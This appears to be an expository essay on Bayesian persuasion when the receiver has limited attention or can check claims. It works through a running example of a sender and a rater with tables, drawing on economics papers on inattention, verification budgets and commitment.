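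Reporting a few extreme answers as "half right" brings the beliefs closer together without changing the scores. These answers come equally from both extremes, so a message of "half right" still earns a 0. At κ = 0.6, the squared distance between the beliefs falls from 2 to 5/3, and 0.6 × 5/3 is exactly 1.

Lipnowski and colleagues say that the sender downplays the state when he presents right or wrong answers as half-right, and exaggerates it when he presents half-right answers as right or wrong. They prove that the best policy is always full disclosure, silence, downplaying or exaggerating. In their example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam in which the answer to each question is true, false or uncertain. If attention takes the student fairly little effort, she should teach some of the true and false cases as uncertain. If it takes a lot of effort, she should stress only one side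 of the uncertain cases.

The table compares full disclosure with the best policy for the rater at several prices. The total loss is the squared error plus the cost of her effort.

| Price of attention (κ) | Best policy for accuracy | Squared error | Total loss | Squared error under full disclosure | Total loss under full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Reveal everything | 0 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.267 |
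| 0.60 | Present 7% of right and wrong answers as half right | 0.045 | 0.396 | 0.222 | 0.356 |
| 0.85 | Present 24% of right and wrong answers as half right | 0.163 | 0.521 | 0.222 | 0.411 |
| 0.87 | Present every half-right answer as right | 0.167 | 0.457 | 0.222 | 0.416 |
| 1.80 | Present 79% of half-right answers as right and the rest as wrong | 0.205 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.622 |
| 2.50 | Reveal nothing | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

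As κ rises from 0.5, the sender has to disguise more and more extreme answers to keep the rater reading. At about 0.86, he would have to disguise a quarter of them. He then switches abruptly to a policy with only two messages. One identifies the wrong answers, and the other covers all the right and half-right ones, which get a score of 1/2. (Grouping the half-right answers with the wrong ones would work equally well here, because right and wrong answers are equally common.)

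The average squared error is 1/6 both just before and just after the switch, but the errors become smaller and more frequent. One answer in six gets a score that is off by 1 just before the switch, while two in three get a score that is off by 1/2 just after it. An employer who can tolerate small errors but not large ones would want the sender to switch earlier.

The switch also affects whether the rater benefits when attention takes less effort. If κ falls from 0.87 to 0.85, the sender goes back to three messages, which are harder to tell apart. Her errors barely change, but the extra effort raises her total loss from 0.457 to 0.521, and the loss does not return to 0.457 until κ falls to about 0.7. So a receiver can be worse off when attention takes less effort, even if the sender only wants her to decide well.

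### If the sender counts her effort

In every row of the table, the rater's total loss is at least as high under the sender's policy as under full disclosure. This holds in general, because full disclosure lets her choose anything she could have chosen from a restricted menu. A sender who counted her effort in full would want exactly what she wants and would never withhold anything. The claim that too much information is harmful is therefore about the quality of decisions. It is strongest when other people bear the consequences, such as when an employer relies on the ratings. If only the rater is affected, withholding evidence to make her work harder is paternalistic, and she would be right to object.

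Many senders presumably care somewhat about the receiver's effort. Lipnowski and colleagues show that a best policy still exists for such a sender, and in the three-state example we can work out when he withholds evidence. If he gives her effort a weight of α, between 0 and 1, he ranks policies using ακ in place of κ. When ακ is above 0.5, he agrees that the shortcut is sensible, so he discloses everything and lets her take it. When ακ is below 0.5, he would like her to read more than she wants to. He withholds evidence unless α is at least 0.83 when κ = 0.6, 0.5 when κ = 1, and 0.28 when κ = 1.8. The case for withholding is therefore most fragile when attention takes a lot of effort (high κ), which is where one might expect it to be strongest.

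### What the sender has to know

The best downplaying policy leaves the rater only just willing to read carefully, so a small error in the sender's estimate of κ can make it worse than full disclosure. Suppose he designs the policy for a κ of 0.6, but her actual κ is 0.65. She goes back to the shortcut, which is now less accurate because of the answers he disguised. Her squared error is 0.280, compared with 0.222 under full disclosure. If he instead leaves a margin by designing the policy for a κ of 0.8, she reads carefully and her error is 0.138. This is still better than full disclosure, but it achieves only about half of the possible gain.

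Experiments by Bronchetti et al. suggest that people may be uncertain or systematically wrong about their own attention costs, and that experience and feedback do not necessarily correct this. A sender would have to design his policy around what the rater thinks reading will cost her, since that determines how much she reads.

A well-meaning sender still needs commitment. Once the rater has decided to read carefully, a sender with a right answer would rather show her the decisive evidence than disguise the answer as half right. If she expects him always to disclose everything, she takes the shortcut instead of reading carefully. The two-message policy is less vulnerable to this problem because a well-meaning sender has no reason to misuse its only two labels, "wrong" and "right or half right".

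### Why withholding does not reveal a motive

A well-meaning sender and a self-interested one can choose the same policy. Suppose 30 out of 100 answers are right, 30 are half right and 40 are wrong, κ is 1, and an employer publishes every answer that scores at least 1/2.

A sender who cares only about accurate scores presents all the half-right answers as right. The rater gives the 60 answers presented as right a score of 1/2 and the other 40 a score of −1. Her squared error is 0.15, compared with 0.21 under full disclosure. With these proportions, every other outcome is worse for the sender.

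A different sender might want as many answers published as possible. He can add exactly 30 half-right answers to the 30 right ones before the average drops below 1/2, and fewer if he includes any wrong ones. He therefore also presents all the half-right answers as right, and gets 60 published. Someone who examined the evidence from both senders, however carefully, would find no difference.

The two senders behave differently once attention takes less effort. When κ falls to 0.5 or less, the well-meaning sender discloses everything, because the rater will now read it all. The self-interested sender still presents half-right answers as right, because full disclosure would cut his published answers from 60 to 30. A sender who keeps withholding evidence once reading is easy is therefore harder to excuse. Withholding is also harder to excuse when the only question is whether an answer is right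 or wrong, because with a single issue the rater's limited attention gives the sender no reason to withhold.

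## Limited attention when the sender is self-interested

The sender needs the rater to read his evidence, even if she has no other way to learn. When reading was free, his best policy got him 60 approvals per 100 answers and left her as well off as if she had rejected everything, so if reading takes any effort, she will ignore that evidence and reject all 100. Bloedel and Segal find that a self-interested sender therefore reveals more than he would to a receiver who reads without effort.

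How much more the sender reveals depends on how hard the information is to read. *Competitive Disclosure of Information to a Rationally Inattentive Consumer* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2021) gives the example of doctors and pharmaceutical companies. It cites an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours just to skim one month's research relevant to general practice. The companies may not falsify their results, but they can choose how much to publish and what to put in a footnote.

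### Paying for attention with information

In *Persuasion under costly learning*, Wei (2021) studies this problem with two states, two actions and a sender who always wants approval. As in Lipnowski and colleagues' model of a well-meaning sender, the receiver may ignore part of the evidence, and learning about the state is costly for her.

We can solve the running example using the cost that Jain and Whitmeyer adopt, which is κ times the expected squared change in the rater's probability that the answer is right. Suppose the sender's message leaves her at a low posterior l or a high posterior h. At h, approving is better for her than rejecting by 2h − 1. If she reads a little less carefully, she will sometimes take a favourable message for an unfavourable one. Each such slip loses her 2h − 1 and saves her κ(h − l)² in attention. She therefore reads everything only if

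2h − 1 ≥ κ(h − l)².

The sender maximizes approvals subject to this condition. For p = 0.3 and κ below about 0.82, he sets l = 0 and chooses the lowest h that keeps the receiver reading, which is (1 − √(1 − κ))/κ. Above that κ, being certain that an answer is wrong takes too much of her attention, so he keeps h at 0.7 and raises l, leaving some right answers out of the recommended group. At κ = 2.5 she stops reading.

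| Price of attention (κ) | Posteriors after the message | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections | Spent on attention | Receiver's total loss | Total loss under full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.50 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 and 0.53 | 0.268 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.282 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 | 0 and 0.59 | 0.212 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.255 | 0.105 |
| 0.8 | 0 and 0.69 | 0.134 | 0 | 0.094 | 0.228 | 0.168 |
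| 1.2 | 0.12 and 0.70 | 0.092 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.262 | 0.244 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 and 0.70 | 0.032 | 0.226 | 0.038 | 0.296 | 0.295 |
| 2.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The rater does best when κ is about 0.82. If reading is much easier than that, she will read almost anything, so the sender can offer evidence of little value. If reading is much harder, even good evidence is not worth the effort. The last column shows that the sender's response is why she does worse at low κ, since under full disclosure her loss would fall steadily to zero as reading became easier.

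When l = 0, she approves p/h of the answers and gains 2h − 1 = κh² on each, so her decisions improve by κph. The effort of reading offsets κ(ph − p²) of this, leaving a net gain of κp². She keeps this small surplus because the sender has to make the last and most tiring part of her reading worthwhile, and the earlier parts are easier. The surplus shrinks to zero as κ does, because no part of the reading is then tiring.

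The sender's approvals fall from 60 per 100 at κ = 0 to 31 at κ = 1.2 and none at κ = 2.5. He always wants reading to be easier, but the rater sometimes wants it to be harder. This is also true when an entropy cost on what she learns about the state replaces the squared-distance cost. Her total loss then rises from about 0.25 to 0.26 as λ falls from 0.25 to 0.1.

The sender gives the receiver some information to get her attention, but according to Jain and Whitmeyer's summary of Wei's results, she always learns strictly less than she would choose to learn under full disclosure. Bertomeu, Hu and Liu, in *Disclosure and Investor Inattention*, find a comparable hump when companies decide whether to disclose news to investors. More attention at first makes disclosure more likely, because it helps investors take in the news. Beyond some point it makes disclosure less likely, because attentive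 investors are better at recognising bad news, which companies prefer to withhold.

### When the receiver has to decipher the message

In Bloedel and Segal's model, the receiver incurs an entropy cost to learn which message the sender sent. After learning the disclosure policy, but before the message arrives, she chooses how carefully to read it. A bare recommendation does not work as it does when reading is free, because she may ignore or misread it.

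How much the sender can gain depends on whether the rater's attention cost comes from learning about the state or from deciphering the message, including its noise. Suppose p = 0.3 and λ = 0.1. In the first case, the sender can get about 50 approvals per 100 answers, with a posterior of 0.56 when he recommends approval. In the second, his best posterior is about 0.64, and he gets 43 approvals because the rater still overlooks about 8% of his recommendations to approve.

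With more than two states, the sender must also decide how much detail to give, and well-meaning and self-interested senders choose differently. In *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, Bloedel and Segal (2021) assume that the receiver chooses whether to act and that the stakes vary from case to case. A well-meaning sender who ignores the receiver's effort fully reveals low stakes but does not distinguish intermediate stakes from high ones. A self-interested sender may give detailed information about cases where he and the receiver disagree about whether she should act.

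To see why, suppose that half of the answers are right and half are wrong, and that half of each group concern minor questions and half major ones. Approving a right answer gains the rater 1 on a minor question and 3 on a major one. Approving a wrong answer loses her the same amounts, and rejecting an answer gains or loses nothing. She reads at an entropy cost with λ = 0.5. If approving after some message is worth v to her on average, the standard rational-inattention formula says that she approves with probability

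P·e^(v/λ) / (1 − P + P·e^(v/λ)),

where P is her overall approval rate. She therefore makes most of her mistakes on messages with v close to zero, where mistakes matter least. The table compares three truthful policies, with values calculated for this example.

| What the sender reports | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections | Loss from wrong decisions | Total loss including attention |
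|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, and always whether the question is minor or major | 0.500 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.314 |
| Only right or wrong | 0.500 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.337 |
| Right or wrong, and minor or major for wrong answers only | 0.525 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.051 | 0.325 |

A sender who cares only about good decisions prefers the second policy. When every wrong answer carries the same label, the rater must treat each one as a possible major error, so she reads more carefully and approves only 1.8% of them. Bloedel describes this policy as giving a definitive recommendation when the correct action is clear-cut.

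A sender who wants approvals prefers the third policy. The rater takes less care when she can see that an error is minor, so she approves 13% of the wrong answers to minor questions. She almost never approves a wrong answer to a major question, but the sender still gains because he counts every approval equally. He gives no detail about the right answers because it would lead her to overlook more of the right answers to minor questions. He could do even better by mixing some wrong answers in with the right ones, as in ordinary persuasion.

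The rater's total loss is lower under the third policy than under the second, even though she approves more than three times as many wrong answers. She could always ignore the distinction between minor and major errors, and with this cost of attention, ignoring it takes no effort. Bloedel and Segal's statement that this detail "distracts" the receiver can therefore give the wrong impression. The harm falls on people who care about wrong approvals but do not share her effort, such as her employer. With other costs of attention, a sender can change how hard the message is to read without changing its content, for example through the colour or font of a product description, which Bloedel mentions.

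With only two states, a well-meaning sender should again disclose everything rather than simplify his messages. Bloedel and Segal show that the same is true if the receiver's capacity for reading is fixed. Simple labels help by getting her to read more, which she cannot do with a fixed capacity. If he could not commit, a well-meaning sender would exaggerate, and he could then convey at most whether she should act.

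### Readers who take in everything or nothing

In Dall'Ara's simplified model of attention, the receiver's effort is the probability that she takes in the message, regardless of its content. If she doesn't take it in, she acts on her prior. The sender therefore needs her to pay attention, which Dall'Ara calls the extensive margin, and then needs the message to lead her to the action he wants, which is the intensive margin. More informative evidence makes attention more worthwhile, but it also identifies more of the cases in which she should refuse.

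In Yang's market, quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the price is 0.6. Suppose customers cannot check products themselves and have to pay a fee to take in the platform's recommendation. If they don't pay it, they buy nothing, because the average quality of 0.5 is below the price. The platform does best by recommending every product with quality above a cutoff t. The recommendations are then worth (1 − t)(t/2 − 0.1) to a customer, and the platform sets t so that this equals the fee.

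A fee of 0.04 raises t from 0.20 to 0.32 and cuts sales from 80% to 68%. At 0.08, the platform has to disclose everything that matters to the customer, and it sells only the 40% of products that are worth the price. Above 0.08, it sells nothing.

The platform again groups its best products with mediocre ones so that the average quality is high enough to sell both. Here the best products also help make the recommendation worth customers' attention. If the platform announced its best products separately, customers would still buy them, but it would have to recommend fewer of the mediocre ones.

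Dall'Ara proves a similar result when the sender does not know how demanding each receiver is or how costly she finds attention. Each receiver acts if the expected state is above her own cutoff. If the distribution of cutoffs has a single peak, an optimal policy for the sender is to reveal every state below some level and pool all the states above it. Below the peak, each further rise in the expected state persuades more receivers than the last, so the sender gains by spreading expected states out. Above the peak, each further rise persuades fewer, so he prefers to pool.

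Receivers pay attention if and only if their cutoffs lie in an interval around the prior average. Someone who would buy almost anything, or almost nothing, has little to learn from a recommendation. Dall'Ara shows that a single policy can reproduce the result of any menu of policies from which receivers would choose, so the sender does not need to offer different evidence to different people. Bloedel and Segal's self-interested sender also pools the favourable states, but he has to allow for misreading, whereas Dall'Ara's receivers perfectly understand any message they take in.

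Dall'Ara also proves that, under some conditions, the sender reveals more when attention has a small cost than when it is free. This supports Wei's result in a setting where there are many states and the sender doesn't know the receivers' costs. Dall'Ara's result covers only small costs, so it does not imply that disclosure would keep rising as costs grow.

The best policy changes if the sender also values attention for its own sake, as when a government owns a media outlet that earns advertising revenue. Dall'Ara shows that the sender may then split the pooled states into two groups, in effect reporting "good" and "very good" separately. The extra distinction gives more demanding receivers a reason to tune in.

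### Persuading in instalments

A sender can sometimes get around limited attention by spreading evidence over several messages. Zhang (2024), in *Receiver Inattention and Persuading to Be Persuaded*, gives the example of a founder who asks an investor for 0.6 billion dollars. Her idea is equally likely to be worth 1 billion or nothing. If the investor had unlimited attention, the founder could get the money with probability 5/6, but the pitch this requires is too complicated for the time she has.

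She has two shorter pitches. If the idea is good, the stronger one goes well with probability 0.8 and the weaker one with probability 0.6. If the idea is bad, each goes well with probability 0.2. Starting with the stronger pitch succeeds half the time, but if it fails, the investor's belief drops to 0.2 and neither pitch can revive his interest. If the weaker pitch fails, his belief drops only to 1/3, and the stronger pitch can still persuade him. Starting with the weaker pitch and following up with the stronger one succeeds 64% of the time.

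The founder thus gains by holding back the stronger pitch at first, but the investor loses. His expected profit is 0.1 billion if she opens with the stronger pitch and 0.076 billion if she keeps it in reserve, not counting the extra time he spends listening. Zhang finds that instalments never help a sender whose receiver has unlimited attention, and that no number of instalments can fully make up for limited attention.

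### Two senders

In Jain and Whitmeyer's model, competition leads senders to disclose everything only if attention is costly enough. Suppose two senders each submit an answer and the rater must choose one. Each answer is right with probability 0.3, independently of the other, and each sender wants her to choose his. She gains 1 if the chosen answer is right, and she loses κ times the expected squared change in her beliefs about each answer, which is the cost of attention. She reads one sender's evidence first and then decides whether to read the other's.

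If κ is at least 0.83, there is an equilibrium in which both senders disclose everything and the rater reads only one sender's evidence. At κ = 1, she reads until her belief in that sender's answer is either 0.05 or 0.55. She chooses his answer at 0.55, and at 0.05 she chooses the other answer without reading anything about it. If he withheld evidence, she could read the other sender's instead and decide just as well. She would still choose each answer half of the time, so he gains nothing by withholding.

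Below 0.83, she would want to read some of both senders' evidence. A sender she reads second can then benefit by withholding evidence, so full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium.

At κ = 1, the rater chooses a right answer 42.5% of the time. With free attention, she does so only 40% of the time in the informative equilibrium that Jain and Whitmeyer describe, because the senders disclose less. They present this as a case in which attention costs improve her choice. But after subtracting her attention cost of 0.0625, she is worse off at κ = 1, with a payoff of 0.3625 instead of 0.40.

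There is always another equilibrium, in which neither sender discloses anything and the rater picks an answer at random, so competition makes full disclosure possible but not certain. The full-disclosure result also relies on the rater being able to ignore surplus evidence without effort. *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2017) shows that firms competing for attention can overload consumers and leave them knowing less. A single firm required to disclose information may even overload them deliberately to hide the facts that matter.

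### A cost of reading and a cost of checking

The same fall in cost can have opposite effects on wrong approvals, depending on whether the rater pays to read the sender's message or to learn the truth independently. Suppose she pays a fixed fee c in either case and makes no errors. If the fee is for reading, she must decide whether to pay before the message arrives. The sender's recommendations must therefore save her at least c compared with rejecting everything, so he can get at most 2p − c approvals, of which p − c are wrong. If the fee is for a perfect independent check, he gets pc/(1 − c) wrong approvals, as in the earlier calculation of the cap. The table gives both results for p = 0.3.

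| Fee c | Wrong approvals, fee for reading | Total loss, fee for reading | Wrong approvals, fee for checking | Total loss, fee for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

Cutting a fee for reading from 0.20 to 0.05 more than doubles wrong approvals but leaves the rater's total loss unchanged, because the sender takes everything the rater saves. The same cut to a fee for checking removes about four-fifths of wrong approvals. In Yang's market, cutting the fee from 0.08 to 0.01 lowers the platform's cutoff from 0.60 to 0.23 if customers pay to read the recommendation, but raises it from 0.25 to 0.50 if they pay for a perfect check of the product.

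Cutting κ can also raise or lower the rater's total loss, depending on whether she can do her own research. With the squared-distance cost, cutting κ from 1.2 to 0.2 raises her loss from 0.262 to 0.282 if she can learn only from the sender. If she can do her own research, as in the model by Matysková and Montes, the same cut lowers it from 0.027 to zero.

This is because easier checking gives her a better alternative to trusting the sender, so he has to offer her more. Easier reading doesn't improve that alternative, which is still to reject every answer and lose 0.30. It only reduces what he must offer to keep her attention. A tool that summarises the sender's quotations makes reading easier, while a tool that searches other sources makes checking easier, although a buyer might think of both as saving the rater time.

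A lower reading fee does help a rater who can also check. Suppose she can buy a perfect check for 0.10 whether or not she has read the sender's message. The sender then has to make his recommendations 90% reliable to keep her from checking them, which limits wrong approvals to 0.033. If the reading fee falls from 0.05 to 0.01, he can't offset her savings by giving her worse evidence, because she would start checking. Her total loss falls from 0.083 to 0.043, whereas without the check it would have stayed at 0.30.

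## Limited numbers of checks and checking rules fixed in advance

In most of the calculations so far, the rater could check any answer she doubted if she was willing to make the effort, and she decided whether to check after seeing the message. But a rater with an hour for a hundred answers will run out of time however little effort each check takes, and an employer who runs an inspection scheme tends to set the rules beforehand. Changing either assumption can matter more than a large change in the effort each check takes.

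### A budget of checks

The cap derived here is a calculation for the running example, not a published result. Checks are perfect and cost c each. The rater can make at most b checks per answer on average and can spread them over a large batch as she likes. For example, b = 0.3 gives her 30 checks for 100 answers.

Suppose that the sender sorts the answers into two piles, those he recommends and those he shows to be wrong. He can deter her from checking, as before, by making his recommendations reliable enough, which leaves him pc/(1 − c) wrong approvals. Or he can behave as if she could not check, and recommend a share 2p of the answers, half of them wrong. She then spends her whole budget on the recommended pile. Each check catches a wrong answer half of the time, and she approves the rest of the pile unseen. Any reliability between these two does worse than one of them, so for b up to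 2p,

sender's gain = the larger of p − b/2 and pc/(1 − c).

At p = 0.3 and c = 0.05, the sender's gain is 0.25 for b = 0.1, 0.15 for b = 0.3 and 0.016 for b = 0.6. The value of c has no effect on the sender until the receiver can check about 57 answers out of 100. Below that, she can check only some of his recommendations, so her threat to check is too weak for c to matter.

When the number of checks is limited, raising the limit can reduce wrong approvals more than lowering the fee per check. With 30 checks per 100 answers, cutting the fee from 0.05 to 0.01 saves the rater 0.012 per answer but leaves all 15 wrong approvals in place. Ten more checks would remove five of them. The fee would affect the sender only if it exceeded one third.

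A sender who can use a third pile does better when the budget is fairly large. Suppose that the rater has 60 checks for 100 answers. The sender strongly recommends about 18 answers, of which 71% are right, and labels another 60 as doubtful, of which just over 29% are right. He shows the rest to be wrong. Left to herself, the rater would approve the strong recommendations and reject the doubtful answers. A check on a strong recommendation prevents a mistake 29% of the time, and a check on a doubtful answer does so very slightly more often. She therefore spends all 60 checks on the doubtful pile, where she finds about 18 right answers, and approves the strong recommendations unseen, including 5 wrong ones. The doubtful answers are decoys. They are worth using when b is above 4p/3, and for budgets from there up to 2p the sender's gain is

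b × (1 − √(1 − p/b))².

The table lists wrong approvals for p = 0.3 and c = 0.05. The last column covers random audits, where someone checks a share b of all answers regardless of what the sender says about them.

| Checks per answer (b) | Two piles | Decoys allowed | Random audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
| 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.210 |
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
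| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.150 |
| 0.6 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.120 |

Like the compulsory checks in Yang's market, random audits don't change the sender's policy, so his gain is p(1 − b). Many of them also go to answers he has already shown to be wrong. An audit prevents a wrong approval 30% of the time, compared with 50% for a check targeted at a recommended answer. Targeted checks do better throughout the table, even when the sender misdirects them.

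The decoys work only because the rater chooses her checks after seeing the piles. If she could commit in advance to checking every answer she would otherwise approve, 60 checks would always be enough, because the sender can never persuade her to approve more than 60 answers. The sender would then gain nothing, and her total loss would fall from 0.081 to at most 0.03.

### A limit on what the sender can transmit

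The sender's side can also have a limited capacity, and that kind of limit does nothing for the rater. Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, consider a sender who has n independent cases to report on and can use a noisy channel only k times. If μ is the prior, and the receiver ends up with belief μₘ with probability λₘ, these beliefs must satisfy

Σ λₘ H(μₘ) ≥ H(μ) − (k/n) × C.

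H is Shannon entropy, and C is the capacity of the channel, the most information that one use can carry. The left side is the average remaining uncertainty. The inequality means that communication cannot remove more uncertainty per case than the channel can carry.

In the running example, a prior of 0.3 has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so full disclosure would need 0.88 bits per answer. The sender's best policy needs only 0.28 bits, so a channel that carries 0.3 bits per answer has enough capacity for that policy but not for full disclosure.

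With only 0.1 bits per answer, the sender gets at most about 42 approvals out of 100, half of them wrong. He can no longer prove that any answer is wrong, so the rater also rejects about 9 right ones. Her loss is still 0.30, because she is indifferent between approving and rejecting whenever she approves. A narrower channel replaces some wrong approvals with wrong rejections. A word limit on the sender's evidence may therefore please an employer who counts only wrong approvals, without making the rater's decisions more accurate.

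### A checking rate that responds to the sender's policy

In the model by Pramanik and colleagues, the receiver sees how the sender discloses and then sets a single probability of checking, q, that applies to every message. The receiver resembles an acquirer that decides how thorough an audit to order after seeing how openly the target company reports, or an insurer that hires specialists to investigate claims.

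Let z be the rate of mistakes the rater would make if she relied on the sender's evidence alone. A check reveals the truth, so raising q slightly prevents mistakes at the rate z. She raises q until the marginal cost of checking equals this benefit:

c′(q) = z.

The receiver's total cost of checking with probability q is c(q). Pramanik and colleagues assume that the first small amount of checking costs almost nothing and that the cost of checking with certainty is too high to be worthwhile. The receiver checks with higher probability when the sender's evidence is worse.

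The sender's gain is (1 − q)z, since he profits from a misleading recommendation only if it goes unchecked. He could lower z by disclosing more, which would also lower q. As noted earlier, he never discloses less than he would to a rater who cannot check. He discloses more if reducing z by 1% increases 1 − q, the chance of going unchecked, by more than 1%.

Whether that happens depends on the shape of the cost function. Suppose the marginal cost is −k ln(1 − q), where a lower k means a lower cost of checking. The chance of escaping a check is then e^(−z/k), and the sender's gain is greatest at z = k. He therefore reduces z to k when k is below 0.3 and leaves it at 0.3 when k is higher. The table shows results for p = 0.3.

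| k | Posterior when the sender recommends approval | Answers checked | Wrong approvals | Spent on checks | Receiver's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.165 | 0.061 | 0.226 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.190 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.074 | 0.053 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.063 |

When the checking cost k is below 0.3, lowering it further does not lead to more checking, because the sender improves his evidence just enough to keep the checking rate at 63%.

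If the marginal cost is instead kq/(1 − q), which climbs more steeply as q approaches 1, the sender's gain becomes kz/(k + z), which rises with z for every k. He therefore never improves his evidence, however small k is, and the rater can benefit only from the checks themselves. At k = 0.1, she checks 75% of the answers and her total loss is 0.139.

Pramanik and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the receiver gains overall, because she pays for the checks, and they give a condition under which she does. The condition always holds if not checking is free. She could choose q = 0 and do at least as well as in the model without checks, since the sender's evidence is no worse, and the first few checks cost her almost nothing. She could be worse off only if she had to pay a fixed cost even when she checked nothing, such as an idle inspector's salary.

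The rater does better when her checking rate responds to the sender's behavior. With the first cost function and k = 0.1, if she announced a fixed rate before he chose his policy, she would do best to check 95% of the answers. He would then have no reason to improve his evidence, and her total loss would be 0.095, compared with 0.063 if she waited to see how he behaved. A single rate is still wasteful when she waits, because at k = 0.1 three-fifths of her checks go to answers that the sender has already shown to be wrong.

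### Committing before the sender does

Going first would help the rater much more if she could commit to a standard. If she could promise to reject every answer that the sender had not proved right, he would have to prove the right ones, and she would make no mistakes and need no checks. But she would not want to keep that promise when a recommended but unproved answer was 90% likely to be right.

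In *Resisting Persuasion*, Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris (2017) look for commitments that the receiver would keep. Their receiver arranges to lose something if she does what the sender wants. For instance, a regulator about to meet lobbyists for a tax break publicly promises to abolish it, so she will lose credibility if she later gives in. The numbers are the same as in the prosecutor example.

Suppose that each approval costs the rater 0.5, whether the answer is right or wrong. She then needs a posterior of 0.75 to approve, so the sender gets 40 approvals, only 10 of them wrong. But she pays 0.5 on each of the 40, which adds 0.20 to her loss and brings the total back to 0.30. Tsakas and colleagues prove that, for any fixed cost low enough to leave persuasion possible, the benefit of better evidence exactly offsets the cost.

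A random cost does better, provided that the rater learns the amount only after the sender has chosen his policy. Suppose approving costs either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The sender can design his policy for the zero-cost case alone, using posteriors of 0 and 1/2, and get 60 approvals half of the time. Or he can reveal everything and get 30 approvals every time. Both policies give him 30 approvals on average, so a slightly higher chance that approving costs 1 would make him strictly prefer to reveal everything. The rater then makes no mistakes and incurs the cost only for approving right answers, half of the time.

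The next table, calculated from Tsakas and colleagues' formulas, also includes the best random cost. This cost is zero with probability 1/2 and otherwise equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

| Cost of approving | Posterior when the sender recommends approval | Wrong approvals | Cost paid | Receiver's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
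| 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| The best random cost | 1 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

With the best random cost, the rater approves with probability equal to her posterior whenever that posterior is at least 1/2. An answer that is 70% likely to be right gets approved 70% of the time, so the sender gains nothing by mixing wrong answers with right ones. The rater's loss is 0.075, the same as if she could buy perfect checks for 0.2 each, even though she never checks anything. The journal version, *Resisting persuasion* (2021), likewise concludes that only a random cost can improve the receiver's payoff.

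In the regulator's case, the random cost could come from legal advice she has requested but not yet received, since ignoring it would hurt her if it turned out to be against the tax break. It is harder to think of a natural source for a rater. A fixed cost is simpler, because her employer can impose it by deducting half a point for every approval. Wrong approvals then fall from 30 to 10 per 100 answers, and she is no worse off than before. The deduction has to stay below one point, because above that she would reject everything.

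A receiver may also make a commitment after the sender's public message. In *Bayesian Persuasion Followed by Receiver's Mechanism Design* (Yamashita and Zhu, 2022), she offers the sender a contract designed to draw out his private information. When the sender is fully informed, his public message is less informative than in ordinary persuasion, but both parties are better off. The public message alone is a misleading measure of what the receiver ends up knowing.

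### One check for an answer with several parts

When checks are limited, a listener must also choose what to check within a single answer. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who can verify only one aspect of a speaker's case, such as an employer with time to interview one of a candidate's two former bosses. The speaker knows the whole case, can say anything and always wants acceptance. The listener commits to a rule for what to check and when to accept, aiming to make as few mistakes as possible.

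Suppose that an answer is right only if both of its claims are sound, and the rater can check only one of them. Consider an answer with two sound claims, one in which only the first is sound, and one in which only the second is. In each case, the sender will say that both claims are sound. Whichever claim the rater checks, she will accept the answer in which only that claim is sound. If she rejects without checking, she rejects the good answer. So however she randomises, her probabilities of a mistake on these three answers add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle, after the shape the three cases form on a grid, and use it to find the best rule by linear programming.

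The best rule for two aspects is always simple. If the speaker admits that his case is bad, the listener rejects it. Otherwise she rejects it, checks the first aspect or checks the second, and needs at most one toss of a fair coin to choose. If she checks an aspect, she accepts if the speaker told the truth about it. Such a rule can always keep her mistakes to at most a third of cases.

Listening to a biased speaker can help a listener choose what to check. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, each of two aspects has a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the listener should accept if the scores add up to at least 1. If she ignores the speaker, her best rule is to check one aspect and accept if it scores at least 1/2, and she makes a mistake in a quarter of cases. If she accepts only when he can show her an aspect that scores at least 2/3, she makes a mistake in a sixth of cases.

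Random checks are sometimes better than any fixed choice. Suppose an answer rests on three quotations, each equally likely to be sound or unsound, and is right if at least two are sound. A rater who checks one quotation without consulting the sender makes mistakes on 25% of answers. The best rule is to have the sender name two quotations, check one of them at random, and approve the answer if that quotation is sound. A right answer always passes, because the sender can name two sound quotations. An answer with only one sound quotation passes half of the time, so the rater makes mistakes on about 19% of answers. All of these mistakes are wrong approvals, which made up only 12.5% of answers when the rater didn't consult the sender. An employer who cared only about wrong approvals would therefore prefer the rater not to consult the sender.

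The listener does not always have to bind herself to the rule. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that with two aspects, the speaker has an optimal way of answering that makes the listener willing to follow the best rule without being bound to it. *Checking Cheap Talk* assumes that the buyer cannot commit to a rule and finds equilibria of the same kind, in which a seller names the best attributes of a product and the buyer checks one of them at random. In the example with three quotations, the sender gains too, since approvals rise from 50 to 69 per 100.

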